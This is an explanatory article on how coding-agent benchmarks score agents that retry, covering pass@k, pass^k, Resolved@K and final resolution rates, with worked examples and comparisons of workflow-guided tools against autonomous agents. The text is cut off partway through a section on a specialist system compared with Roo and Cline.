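# Scoring coding agents that retry: final resolution versus early-attempt pass rates

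## What counts as an attempt, an episode and a solved task

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools to read files, edit code and run commands, and responding to the output. Developers use them to fix bugs and add features in existing software. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with an automatic check. An agent often gets a task wrong at first, reads the error message and tries again, so the result of a comparison can depend on when the researchers take the score.

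Suppose two tools work on the same 100 bugs. Tool A's first solution fixes the bug in 50 cases, and tool B's does in 42. Both tools are then told which checks failed and may submit more solutions. At the end, A has fixed 58 bugs and B has fixed 71. People who disagree about which tool is better sometimes disagree about what users need, but often they just mean different things by a "try", and published scores are based on several meanings of the word.

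### The agent, the harness and the grader

Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The harness is the program around the model that runs its tool calls, manages its context (the text available to it at a given moment) and ends the run, for instance after a maximum number of steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a score always measures the model and harness together.

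The grader is the check that determines whether a solution solves the task. For code, it is usually a set of tests that the agent normally does not see. Each test is a small program that calls the code and compares what it returns with the right answer. The result depends on the state of the software, not on the agent's closing message. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent that reports a successful booking passes only if the database contains a reservation.

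An episode starts when the agent receives a task and ends when the agent stops or its budget runs out. An attempt is one candidate solution submitted to the grader. An episode may contain several attempts, with many steps between them, such as opening a file or running a test. A test that the agent runs for its own information counts as a step, not an attempt, even if it tries out the solution.

### How SWE-bench marks a task as resolved

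Much of the research on coding agents relies on *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Each task is based on an issue (a bug report or feature request) on the code-hosting site GitHub and the pull request (a proposed code change) that resolved it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues kept only pull requests that also changed the project's tests, then ran those tests before and after the developer's fix. Tests that failed before the fix and passed after it are the task's "fail-to-pass" tests, and tests that passed both times are its "pass-to-pass" tests.

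The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. According to the SWE-bench website, the tests run only after the agent has finished. The grader resets the project to its original state, adds the developer's tests, applies the agent's patch (a file that lists the changed lines) and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes. A test that produces no result counts as a failure, and a patch scores zero if it still does not fit the code after one automatic attempt to repair its format.

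The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so most tests check for regressions, meaning things that worked before the agent's change but no longer work after it. There is no partial credit, so a half-finished fix, a fix that breaks something else and a missing patch all score the same, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains. A pass means only that the patch passed these tests, which can miss faults.

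The issue can be vague. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* shows one in which a user notices that a library ignores one of its settings and asks, "Is there anything I am missing?" The agent has to work out whether this is a bug, and its solution must pass a test that comes from the developer's fix. OpenAI and the benchmark's makers had people review the tasks to remove unclear or unfair ones, and the 500 that remained form SWE-bench Verified.

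In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the full benchmark. On the smaller, cleaner Verified set, Claude Opus 5 had a score of 97.00% as of September 1, 2026, according to the *SWE-bench Verified* results page of Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated. Scores also depend on the harness. On the same page, GPT 5.5 resolved 82.6% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line, and 76.4% in OpenAI's own product, Codex.

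### One bug fix, step by step

The following invented example illustrates the difference between steps and attempts. A bookkeeping program has a function that splits a bill. A user reports that when three people split 10.00, their shares add up to 9.99, and asks that shares always add up to the total. The agent may submit again after a failure.

| | What happens | What it counts as |
|---|---|---|
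| 1 | The agent searches the project and opens the file that contains the function. | Steps |
| 2 | It writes and runs a short script that splits 10.00 three ways. The script prints 9.99. | Steps |
| 3 | It edits the function so that the first person pays the leftover cent, but omits a bracket. The harness rejects the edit. | Step, with an error |
| 4 | It makes the edit again, correctly, and reruns the script, which prints 10.00. | Steps |
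| 5 | It runs the project's existing tests. One fails, because the invoice page expects the shares in a different format. | Step, exposing an error |
| 6 | It corrects the format, reruns the tests, which now pass, and deletes its script. | Steps |
| 7 | It submits the patch. A hidden test splits a refund of 10.00, and the shares add up to only 9.99. | Attempt 1, failed |
| 8 | The harness passes on the failed test. The agent changes the function so that it also handles negative amounts. | Steps |
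| 9 | It submits the new patch, and all hidden tests pass. | Attempt 2, passed |

In an ordinary SWE-bench run, the episode ends at row 7 and the task counts as unresolved. The steps in rows 8 and 9 can happen only if the researchers let the agent see the grader's result and submit again.

The agent goes wrong twice before it submits anything. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as one turn of the agent, with one piece of reasoning and one action. An error is something that goes wrong at a step, and a failure is the final outcome of a run. By these definitions, the missing bracket and the wrong format are errors, and they don't affect the score because the agent recovers from them. The study uses Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, which also tests only the final state of the system and gives no credit for earlier work.

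Recorded runs contain much the same events as the invented run. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) traces the parts of finished patches back to the steps that wrote them, and sorts those steps into exploring, reproducing the bug, probing, fixing, refining and cleaning up. It too defines the resolve rate by the final patch alone.

### Three meanings of "first try"

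Language models behave differently from run to run, so researchers often give an agent the same task several times, each time from a clean start. The "first try" is then whichever of these independent runs was started first. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that repair software with the help of its graphical interface, reports pass@1 from the first run. Its pass@3 counts a task as solved if that run or either of two more solves it. Anthropic likewise explains pass@1 as success on the "first try", where a try is a complete run.

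When the agent can submit again after learning that it failed, the first try is instead the first graded submission, which is attempt 1 in the table. Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FC-SWE*, tested small models this way on SWE-bench Verified. After a failed submission, their system restored the project to its original state and gave the model its failed patch and the test output before the model worked through the task again. They report Resolved@1, the share of tasks solved by the first submission, and Resolved@2, the share solved within two. They distinguish these figures from pass@k because the second submission happens only if the first fails, and it uses feedback from that failure.

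Their results include a real case of two systems changing rank. Nemotron-3-Nano-4B solved 28.2% of the tasks with its first submission and Qwen3.5-4B solved 27.9%. Within two submissions, Qwen3.5-4B was ahead, with 36.3% against 35.8%. These gaps amount to between one and three tasks out of 500, averaged over three repetitions, so chance could easily account for them, and they are little evidence of which model recovers better. Each model gained around eight percentage points from a second submission, much more than the gap between them. A system that already solves 97% of a benchmark with its first submission could gain at most three points from further ones, so the choice of score matters more for weaker models and harder tasks.

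Some people have an even earlier moment in mind, the first edits an agent makes inside a run, as in row 3 of the table, where the agent leaves out a bracket. Benchmarks do not normally grade these edits. To grade them, a researcher would have to save a copy of the project after the first edit and submit it to the grader, which would make that copy an attempt. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) finds that how agents divide their first ten steps between reading code and changing it strongly predicts how many tasks they eventually resolve. Zhao and colleagues examined 1,184 failed runs by models mostly from 2025 and found that in half of them the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. A good opening therefore predicts success, but a score for it would not measure whether the agent solved the task.

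In most agent benchmarks, "pass@1" scores a complete episode, although it sounds like a score for a first draft. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), a paper on an early coding agent, uses both "% Resolved" and "pass@1" for the share of tasks where all tests pass after the final patch is applied. The agent could spend up to four dollars per task, and if it ran over, the harness submitted whatever edits existed. In 51.7% of runs, at least one edit failed. The harness checked each edit for obvious faults such as broken syntax, discarded invalid edits and prompted the agent to try again, and the agent often recovered. If it went on to solve the task, pass@1 counted the run as a full success.

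Liufu and colleagues allowed up to 100 exchanges between model and tools before each submission, so even their "first" result may come after dozens of edits and test runs. A single entry on a public leaderboard may involve even more work. The SWE-bench website lists simple agent loops alongside systems that make several complete runs and systems that review their own work before they submit. Such a system can discard several whole solutions before submitting one and still receive a score for a single try. For comparisons between models, the site therefore also offers a setting in which every model uses the same minimal harness.

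When a benchmark allows one submission per run, pass@1 is a final resolution rate, the share of tasks whose state at the end of the episode passes the grader. It does not penalize agents for mistakes they correct before the episode ends. An early score can differ from the final score only if it is taken partway through the episode. The dispute over penalizing corrected mistakes is therefore about scores taken at the first graded submission or, more rarely, at the first edits. The most common such score is the early-attempt pass rate, the share of tasks solved by the first submission or within the first two or three.

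### Workflow-guided tools and autonomous agents

One side of the dispute holds that early scores favour tools that follow a fixed procedure. This claim relies on Anthropic's distinction between workflows, in which language models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. A workflow-guided tool therefore has main steps that its designers fixed in advance, along with their order. It might always locate the fault, then write a patch, then test it. An autonomous agent chooses its next step throughout the episode, and may go back to reading code after a failed test or skip testing.

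Real systems fall between these extremes. Martinez and Franch (2025), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, studied 80 approaches and distinguished three levels of autonomy. Under fixed execution, the system follows a strict sequence and doesn't choose its route. Under scaffolded execution, people define the stages and the permitted moves between them, and the model decides how to act within and across the stages. Under emergent autonomy, the model has a goal and a set of tools and decides everything else. Even a workflow with a fixed main sequence can let the model choose how to act within one of its steps. Hassan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Software Engineering*, also place such systems on a spectrum, from carrying out a given plan to drawing up the plan.

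SWE-agent illustrates the overlap. The model chooses which files to open and what to change, but the harness always rejects edits with invalid syntax. Martinez and Franch found that no single architecture was consistently the best among the leaderboard entries. Their survey, which ends in July 2025, cannot isolate the effect of architecture because the entries used different models.

Whether a tool follows a workflow or acts autonomously is also separate from whether it tries once or repeatedly. Designers can build retries into a fixed procedure. For example, in one standard workflow that Anthropic describes, one model call writes a solution, another criticises it, and the two alternate in a loop. An autonomous agent can submit its first draft without running any tests. If tool A in the opening example is workflow-guided and leads after the first submission, the reason may be its fixed order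 of steps, or it may be a private round of testing and repair before submission.

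## How pass rates, retries and final results are computed

Researchers use several scores for agents that try more than once, and the names are easy to confuse. The scores differ mainly in whether each try starts afresh or follows a failure, and in whether one success is enough.

| Score | Procedure | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Final resolution rate | Run the agent once per task and grade the state at the end. | How often does a run end with the task solved? |
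| pass@k | Run the agent several times per task, always from a clean start. | How likely is at least one success in k runs? |
| pass^k | Same runs as for pass@k. | How likely is success in all k runs? |
| Resolved@K | After each failed attempt, let the agent submit again, up to K attempts in total. | What share of tasks does the agent solve within K attempts? |
| Conditional recovery | Same attempts as for Resolved@K. | What share of its first-attempt failures does the agent go on to solve? |
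| PASS@(k,T) | Run the agent several times per task, with at most T rounds of interaction in each run. | Do more runs help, or longer ones? |

### Independent runs: pass@k and pass^k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to run the agent k times on each task and count the tasks with at least one success. With few runs, the result depends heavily on luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced a steadier estimate. They ran the model n times on each task, where n is at least k, counted the c correct results, and averaged this quantity over all tasks:

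pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. C(n−c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures, so the fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random all failed. If fewer than k runs failed, every choice includes a success and the fraction is zero.

Suppose an agent solves a task in 3 of 10 runs, and k is 2. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 21 consist of two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.533.

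Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, wanted to know how dependable an agent is. They proposed pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, and estimated it from the same counts:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

In the example, only 3 of the 45 pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 3/45, or 0.067. The same ten runs score 53% if the user needs at least one success in two attempts, and 7% if both must succeed. When k is 1, both formulas reduce to c/n, the plain success rate.

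Chen and colleagues showed that estimating pass@k by treating the observed success rate as the true rate gives a biased result. With the success rate of 0.3, this method gives 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 for pass@2, and the same approach gives 0.3² = 0.09 for pass^2. Chance errors in the observed rate cancel out on average, but they no longer do so after squaring. As a result, the estimates are on average too low for pass@k and too high for pass^k.

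Applying the shortcut to the average of a whole benchmark is a bigger mistake. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 35%. If every task had a 35% chance, pass@2 would be 0.58 and pass^2 would be 0.12. For the actual mix, the values are 0.51 and 0.19. Repeated runs add less than the average suggests because the second success often falls on a task that the agent had already solved. For the same reason, GPT-4o's pass^8 on τ-bench's retail tasks was about 25%, when a uniform chance equal to its single-run average of about 61% would give only 2%.

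A user may not receive a working solution even when pass@k is high because, as Chen and colleagues note, the metric amounts to letting an oracle with knowledge of the tests pick the best of k results. Their model Codex-S, which wrote short functions, solved 37.7% of problems with one sample, and at least one of 100 samples was correct for 77.5%. When the researchers chose one sample without the tests, by taking the one to which the model gave the highest average probability, it was correct for 44.5%. Most of the gain from sampling therefore required a reliable way to recognise the right answer.

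The formula also requires n to be the number of runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake in which evaluators enter the number of unit tests instead. Suppose one agent's solution passes 4 of 10 tests and another's passes 2 of 5. Neither agent has solved its task, but counting tests as runs gives a pass@5 of 0.976 for the first and 1.000 for the second. The scores differ only because the tasks have different numbers of tests.

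In simulated runs, Jiang and colleagues found that this mistake produced scores of 0.96 to 0.98 where the correct values were between 0.00 and 0.12. The simulation indicates how large the error can be, but not how often evaluators make it. A small trial on five real SWE-bench Verified tasks appears to show the underlying problem, since the agent's patches passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but only one of the five resolved its task. Tests of a single patch succeed and fail together, and most of them only check for regressions.

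### Successive attempts: Resolved@K and conditional recovery

Resolved@K describes a different procedure, in which a new attempt follows only after a failure. Liufu and colleagues define it and conditional recovery as two fractions:

Resolved@K = tasks solved by one of the first K attempts / all tasks

Conditional recovery = tasks that the first attempt failed and a later one solved / tasks that the first attempt failed

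Other researchers use the first fraction under different names. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) calls it the "iterative success rate" (ISR@k) and uses it for programming puzzles. Work on programming contests, such as *CP-AGENT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), calls it Refine@K. *InteractBench* (2026), a benchmark of interactive contest problems, reports both refine@5 and pass@5, which is computed from independent runs. The independent runs scored higher.

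Resolved@K can be broken down attempt by attempt. Let h₁ be the share of tasks that the first attempt solves, h₂ the share of the remaining tasks that the second attempt solves, and so on. After the first attempt, a share of 1 − h₁ is still unsolved. The second attempt solves h₂ of that remainder and leaves (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂). After K attempts, the unsolved share is the product of all K factors, so

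Resolved@K = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_K)

Unlike the shortcut for pass@k, the product does not assume that attempts are independent, because each h covers only the tasks that every earlier attempt failed. Wang and colleagues, who derive a similar product for their own agent, make the same point, noting that it follows from the chain rule for conditional probabilities.

Liufu and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B to recover from failed patches, and their results can serve as a check. The table pools the trained model's three repetitions on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 1,500 episodes.

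| Attempt | Unsolved before it | Solved by it | Share solved (h) | Resolved@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 626 | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 874 | 166 | 19.0% | 52.8% |
| 3 | 708 | 65 | 9.2% | 57.1% |
| 4 | 643 | 53 | 8.2% | 60.7% |

For two attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.583 × 0.810 = 52.8%, as in the last column. Conditional recovery after two attempts is h₂, or 19.0%. After four attempts, it is 32.5% (284 of the 874 initial failures).

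The share of remaining tasks solved falls with each attempt, but this alone does not show that the model uses feedback poorly, because easy tasks are solved first. In Milletarì and Kundu's mix of easy and hard tasks, an agent that started afresh each time would solve 35% of tasks on its first run and only about 25% of the rest on its second, even though its chance of solving each task stayed the same.

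By the same arithmetic, a tool with a lower first-attempt score can finish ahead if it recovers enough of its failures. In the opening example of 100 bugs, tool A went from 50 fixed bugs to 58, and tool B from 42 to 71. A recovered 8 of its 50 failures, or 16%, and B recovered 29 of its 58, or 50%. B needed to recover at least 17 of its failures, or 29%, to overtake A. The extra recovery needed grows with the early gap, and a large gap may be impossible to close within the attempts allowed.

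Conditional recovery alone is less suitable for comparing tools because each tool's rate is computed over its own failures. A tool that solves nearly everything on the first attempt has only the hardest tasks left to recover. A weaker tool can have a higher recovery rate because its failures include many easy tasks. Resolved@K avoids this problem by using the same tasks in every tool's denominator, but it doesn't show how many tasks were solved on the first attempt and how many on retries.

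### Aider's two-try benchmark

The benchmark for Aider, an open-source tool for editing code with a language model, is the simplest case, with K = 2. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* page, the current version has 225 programming exercises in six languages. If the model's first solution fails the tests, Aider sends it the errors and prompts it to fix the code. Aider records the pass rate after each try. The headline figure is the rate after the second, so it is a Resolved@2 score, although leaderboards call it a pass rate.

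In a copy of the leaderboard kept by the company Steel.dev, OpenAI's GPT-5 is in first place with 88.0%, or 198 of the 225 exercises. Models with very different first-try pass rates can get the same final score. For example, a model that solves 80% of exercises on the first try and 40% of the rest on the second reaches 88%, as does one that solves only 50% on the first try and 76% of the rest on the second. A user who plans to accept the first answer would much prefer the first model, but a user who runs tests and returns the errors would get the same number of solved exercises from either.

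Counting a second try can change how models compare. In Aider's tests on an older version of the benchmark, which had 133 Python exercises, Claude 3 Opus set a record of 68.4% with two tries, but its single-try performance was only comparable to that of the latest GPT-4 Turbo at the time.

Benchmarks with the same K can handle the second attempt differently. In Aider's benchmark, the model repairs the code it has just written, while under the rules of Liufu and colleagues it starts again from a clean copy of the project. A model that damaged several files on its first attempt would therefore start the second at a disadvantage only under Aider's rules. Both procedures produce legitimate Resolved@2 scores, but comparing those scores would be misleading.

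In both procedures, the tests that grade the solution also determine whether the agent gets another attempt, a setup few users can reproduce. Aider (2024) instead ran 300 SWE-bench tasks with a harness that alternated between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus until one of them produced a solution that looked plausible. The first attempt resolved 20.3% of the tasks, and the first two together resolved 23.6%. These two figures can't be used to calculate h₂, because some first attempts looked plausible but were wrong, and the harness never retried those tasks.

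An episode can then end in two ways, with a real success or with a wrong solution that the system accepts. Suppose the first attempt solves 40 of 100 tasks and the second solves 20% of whatever it receives. With a perfect check, the second attempt receives 60 tasks and solves 12, for a total of 52. If the system wrongly accepts 10 of the failed solutions, the second attempt receives only 50 tasks and solves 10, for a total of 50. Wang and colleagues build this into their theory. If q is the chance of a false acceptance at each attempt, the probability of a real success before any false one is at least

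(1 − q₁) … (1 − q_K) − (1 − h₁) … (1 − h_K)

With no false acceptances, the first product is 1 and the expression becomes the formula for Resolved@K.

### Why pass@k cannot stand in for Resolved@K

Pass@k and final resolution both count a task as solved after one success in several tries. Pass@k measures whether retries can rescue a task only if they are resampling, meaning that each retry starts again without any information from the failure. Chen and colleagues encouraged treating the two scores as the same when they wrote that taking many samples approximates the way programmers iterate and fix bugs. Milletarì and Kundu still summarise pass@k with the question "Can retries rescue the task?", although their model assumes independent runs.

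Independent runs do not influence one another, so an agent with a 30% chance of solving a task has the same chance on its second run, whatever happened in the first. A retry depends on the failure before it, which can raise or lower the chance of success. In the bill-splitting example, an agent that never thinks of refunds could fail repeatedly in fresh runs, then succeed on a retry as soon as it sees the failed refund test. But an agent that sees its old patch may also stick with it. In one case that Liufu and colleagues describe, a model resubmitted the same patch after the tests had rejected it, whereas a fresh run might have taken another approach.

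The pass@k formula is also hard to apply in practice, because a chain of attempts stops at the first success and so does not provide n comparable runs. If the first attempt fails and the second succeeds, entering n = 2 attempts and c = 1 success gives a pass@1 of 0.5, even though the first attempt failed.

Testing whether feedback helps requires both scores, measured on the same tasks with the same number of tries. If Resolved@2 is higher than pass@2, retrying with information from the failure worked better than starting over.

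### More runs or more rounds: PASS@(k,T)

An agent can use extra computation to start more runs or to go further within each run. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, proposed a score that varies the two separately. PASS@(k,T) is the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds when each run may have at most T rounds of interaction with its surroundings, such as searches or commands. The formula is the one for pass@k, with the successes counted separately for each limit:

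PASS@(k,T) = 1 − C(n−c_T, k) / C(n, k)

Here c_T is the number of successes in n runs with limit T. When T = 0, the model must answer without any tools, and the score is ordinary pass@k.

Some tasks need more rounds because one step depends on the result of another. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to search for the film to learn the director's name before it can search for the director. If each run allows only one search, the next run starts without the name the last one found. The same can happen in debugging, such as when a program crashes because of a missing setting and also contains a wrong calculation that the crash hides. If the agent can execute the program only once per run, it will see only the crash each time. A longer run, in which it supplies the setting and executes the program again, exposes both faults.

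Zhai and colleagues tested the idea on question answering, not coding. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a search tool and ran it 64 times on each question at each limit on the number of searches. On 100 questions that required two dependent searches, the untrained model found the right answer at least once for 3 questions with no searches, 67 with one, 76 with two and 77 with five. The benefit of more searches levelled off at two, the number the questions needed.

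The model also scored 67 with a single search, answering two thirds of these questions, so the claim by Zhai and colleagues that no amount of resampling can make up for a missing second search should not be taken too strictly. The tool searched only ten paragraphs per question, so a lucky query could probably hit the deciding paragraph directly. The kind of dependence in their example is real, but a question that looks as if it needs two steps may have a shortcut.

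The ranking of models also changed with k. After reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers to similar questions, the model did slightly worse than the original in single runs with up to five searches, at 33.5% against 36.3%. Over 64 runs, however, it answered 81 of the questions correctly at least once, while the original answered 77. The four-question gap is small, but it shows that two models can swap ranks without feedback or retries, simply because one is more consistent and the other more varied.

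### Solved at some point and solved at the end

Zhai and colleagues also give a proof that PASS@(k,T) never falls as T grows. They argue that a run that finds the answer within two rounds will still find it when five are allowed, because the agent can leave the extra rounds unused.

Their own measurements contradict this. On questions comparing two things, the untrained model answered correctly in 31.6% of single runs with a limit of two searches, 20.1% with three and 18.6% with five. Each figure comes from a separate set of 6,400 runs, so chance would normally change the difference between two of them by about one percentage point, which is too little to explain a drop of 13 points.

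The weak point is the assumption that the agent leaves the extra rounds unused. This holds if the agent behaves the same under both limits and ends the run itself, but not if the limit causes it to answer. An agent that has to answer after two searches may be right, but with three more available it may keep searching, find a misleading paragraph and answer wrongly. This could plausibly explain the drop, though Zhai and colleagues did not test it. They could have made the assumption true by recording one long run for each trial and checking whether it had produced a correct answer by round two, three or five.

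That alternative would measure whether the agent had solved the task at some point. If a grader secretly checked the project after every step of a run, a pass on any check would show this, while a pass on the last check would show that the agent had solved the task at the end. Once a check has passed, the first result stays yes for the rest of the run, but the second can change back to no because a coding agent works on one copy of the project and may overwrite a correct solution. A final resolution rate uses only the last check, so it can fall when agents receive more rounds.

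Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) used this kind of secret grading in *Termination Lag*. They saved the agent's patch after every step and ran the official SWE-bench tests on each distinct version after the run ended, so the results could not influence the agent. The table covers the runs that reached a correct patch at some point. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, and SWE-bench Pro has longer and harder tasks than SWE-bench Verified.

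| Model | Benchmark | Patch stayed correct | Broke, then correct again | Broke, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Verified | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Multilingual | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Verified | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Multilingual | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Verified | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Seed-OSS | Pro | 79% | 17% | 4% |

Most runs that reached a correct patch kept it, and many that broke it later fixed it. Between 1% and 8% ended with a wrong patch. Laguna-XS.2's final resolution rate on SWE-bench Multilingual was 48.0%, and counting the runs that lost a correct patch would raise it to about 52%. The same correction for Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified would add less than half a percentage point.

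These data also allow an estimate of the score after the first edit. Among runs on Verified that ever reached a correct patch, the first change to the source code was already correct in 82% for Qwen3-Coder and 70% for Laguna-XS.2. That is roughly 36% of all tasks for Qwen3-Coder and 41% for Laguna-XS.2, compared with final resolution rates of 43.8% and 56.0%. Laguna-XS.2's lead therefore grew from about 5 percentage points after the first edit to 12 at the end of the run.

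The two meanings of "solved" coincide when the harness ends the episode at the first success, as Aider's benchmark does and as Liufu and colleagues did. The agent then cannot break a solution that has passed, so Resolved@K cannot fall as K grows. ISR@k cannot fall as k grows either, because its formula takes the best result among the first k iterations.

An ordinary SWE-bench run has no such protection, because the hidden tests run only after the agent has finished. The agent works until it chooses to stop or reaches a limit. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI makes an agent that exceeds a token limit submit its current work on the next turn. If the agent is halfway through rewriting a correct patch at that point, the grader receives the half-finished version.

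## Why first attempts can favour workflow-guided tools

Suppose that tool W, which is workflow-guided, solves 50% of tasks with its first attempt and 10% of the remaining failures at each retry. Tool A, an autonomous agent, solves only 35% at first but 30% of the remaining failures at each retry. The formula for Resolved@K gives these totals:

| Attempts allowed | Tool W | Tool A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 35.0% |
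| 2 | 55.0% | 54.5% |
| 3 | 59.5% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 84.4% |

The ranking reverses between the second and third attempts. A benchmark with two attempts, such as Aider's, would put W ahead by half a point, and one with three attempts would put A ahead by almost nine points.

The reversal depends on A's recovery rate staying high, but such rates tend to fall with each attempt, as they did for the model that Liufu and colleagues trained. If A's rate dropped to 10% after its first retry, A would reach 59.1% after three attempts and stay just behind W no matter how many more attempts followed. The example also ignores the resources that retries use and doesn't show whether A recovers by using feedback or by luck.

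### What a workflow settles in advance

The designers of a workflow usually know what kind of task it will handle, so they can write down what an agent would otherwise have to find out. In the bill-splitting example, the agent's first patch failed because it didn't allow for refunds. If a designer of a workflow for that bookkeeping program had once made the same mistake, the workflow could include an instruction to test every change with a negative amount. The workflow could then pass on its first attempt, while an autonomous agent might learn about refunds only after its first patch failed.

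Mehta (2026) describes a similar pattern in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*. In each of 90 runs, an agent built the same web application from the same specification. In 40 runs, the application at first failed to deploy in Docker, a system that packages a program with everything it needs to run. The cause was often a database module that does not compile in a minimal Docker package. All 40 runs fixed the problem after a single message describing the error. Claude Opus 4.6's application deployed on the first attempt in 5 of 26 runs and Opus 4.7's in 18 of 24, but after repairs the two models' average scores were 40.7 and 41.3 out of 42. One line about the database in a workflow could have prevented many of the early failures.

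Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *StructureClaw*, measured the value of built-in knowledge in structural engineering. Their agent turns a request into a computer model of a beam or frame, analyses it and writes a report. They ran nine language models three times each on 50 standard tasks, both with generic guidance and with specialised guidance and checks for particular types of structure. The specialised guidance and checks raised the share of runs that met every requirement from 22.0% to 82.9%. Although 87.0% of runs with generic guidance produced a structural model, only 25.0% produced one that matched the reference.

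This gain did not depend on how the researchers' system organised the work. With the same engineering tools and language model, OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent loop, succeeded in 96.7% of runs, against 97.3% for their system. Designers can therefore sometimes give an autonomous agent the knowledge that a workflow contains, which largely removes the workflow's early advantage.

### Checks and wrong turns

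A workflow can also force checks before it submits anything, and all of that work counts as a single attempt. Agentless, a pipeline for repairing software, always locates the fault, then writes candidate patches, then tests them. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 72 billion parameters to carry out these steps. With one patch per task, it resolved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified. When it wrote 40 patches and 40 tests for each task and submitted the patch that did best on the tests, it resolved 60.4%. Even three patches and three tests gave better results than a majority vote among 40 patches, so running the code helped more than writing extra patches.

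Autonomous agents can also test their work, but some do little testing. *Beyond Resolution Rates* finds that agents succeed more often when they put more effort into validation, and that each agent keeps the same habits on simple and complex tasks. A workflow can require good habits such as validation.

Compulsory checks help only if they test the part that breaks. Mehta gave some agents a browser tool for inspecting the running application. All of them used it, but their results were no more reliable, because most faults were in the build or the local setup, and when a build fails there is no page to inspect. More reasoning did help Opus 4.7, which got everything right on the first attempt in 16 of 18 runs at a higher effort setting, compared with 5 of 18 at the lower setting. An autonomous agent can therefore improve its first attempts without a fixed procedure.

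A fixed procedure also gives the model fewer chances to get stuck. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran three models in six harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and examined the 1,100 runs that failed. In 35% of them, the agent stalled, repeated ineffective actions or exhausted its budget before it finished the repair. These problems accounted for 95% of the failures when Qwen3-Coder-Next ran in SWE-agent, where it resolved 22 tasks. The same model resolved 39 tasks in Agentless, where the median run consisted of four calls to the model. In Agentless, the fixed procedure controls when to move to the next step and when to stop.

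### When the plan does not fit

The same restrictions can make a failed workflow hard to correct. If the pipeline picks the wrong file, every later stage works on that file, and another pass may well pick it again. An autonomous agent can go back and choose a different file. Yang and colleagues note that Agentless methods struggle when a task needs several rounds of incremental changes.

In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026) compared a fixed workflow with autonomous agents at repairing broken data analyses. They took five published studies whose results they could reproduce and inserted errors to create 130 test cases. A repair counted only if the corrected script produced the original results. In the fixed workflow, the harness ran the script, gave the model the error log and asked for a new version, for up to five rounds. The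 autonomous agents, OpenCode and Claude Code, could explore the files, edit them and rerun the analysis for up to 20 minutes.

With the same model, Qwen3-Coder, the workflow repaired 53% to 55% of cases at each of three difficulty levels, even when its prompt included the published paper and all supporting scripts. OpenCode repaired 69% to 82% and Claude Code 82% to 96%. The gap was widest on the easiest cases, which had errors such as wrong file paths and missing packages. An agent can look through the folders for the right path, but the workflow gave the model no way to do so, and extra rounds could not make up for that.

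The agents may also have had better feedback. The workflow triggered another repair when a script crashed, while the agents could rerun an analysis and judge its output. The correct results were stored in the agents' workspace for a final check, but the researchers inspected the logs and found that no agent had read those results before completing its repair.

### A specialist system against Roo and Cline

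The comparison closest to the W and A example comes from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In *Beyond Generalist LLMs*, Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues (2026) built a specialist system that takes a diagram of a business process, such as fulfilling an online order, and creates an AI agent to carry it out. They compared it with two general coding agents, Roo and Cline, on ten processes. All three systems used the same language model.

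The specialist always parses the diagram, writes the code that connects to outside services, writes and tests a tool for each step, and assembles the parts using a template. At each stage, the model receives only the information it needs. Roo and Cline received the same diagrams and service descriptions but chose their own approach. When a system reported that it had finished, the researchers tested the result on sample inputs that covered every branch of the process. If the test failed, they returned the error to the system, which could make repairs until the result passed or progress stopped.

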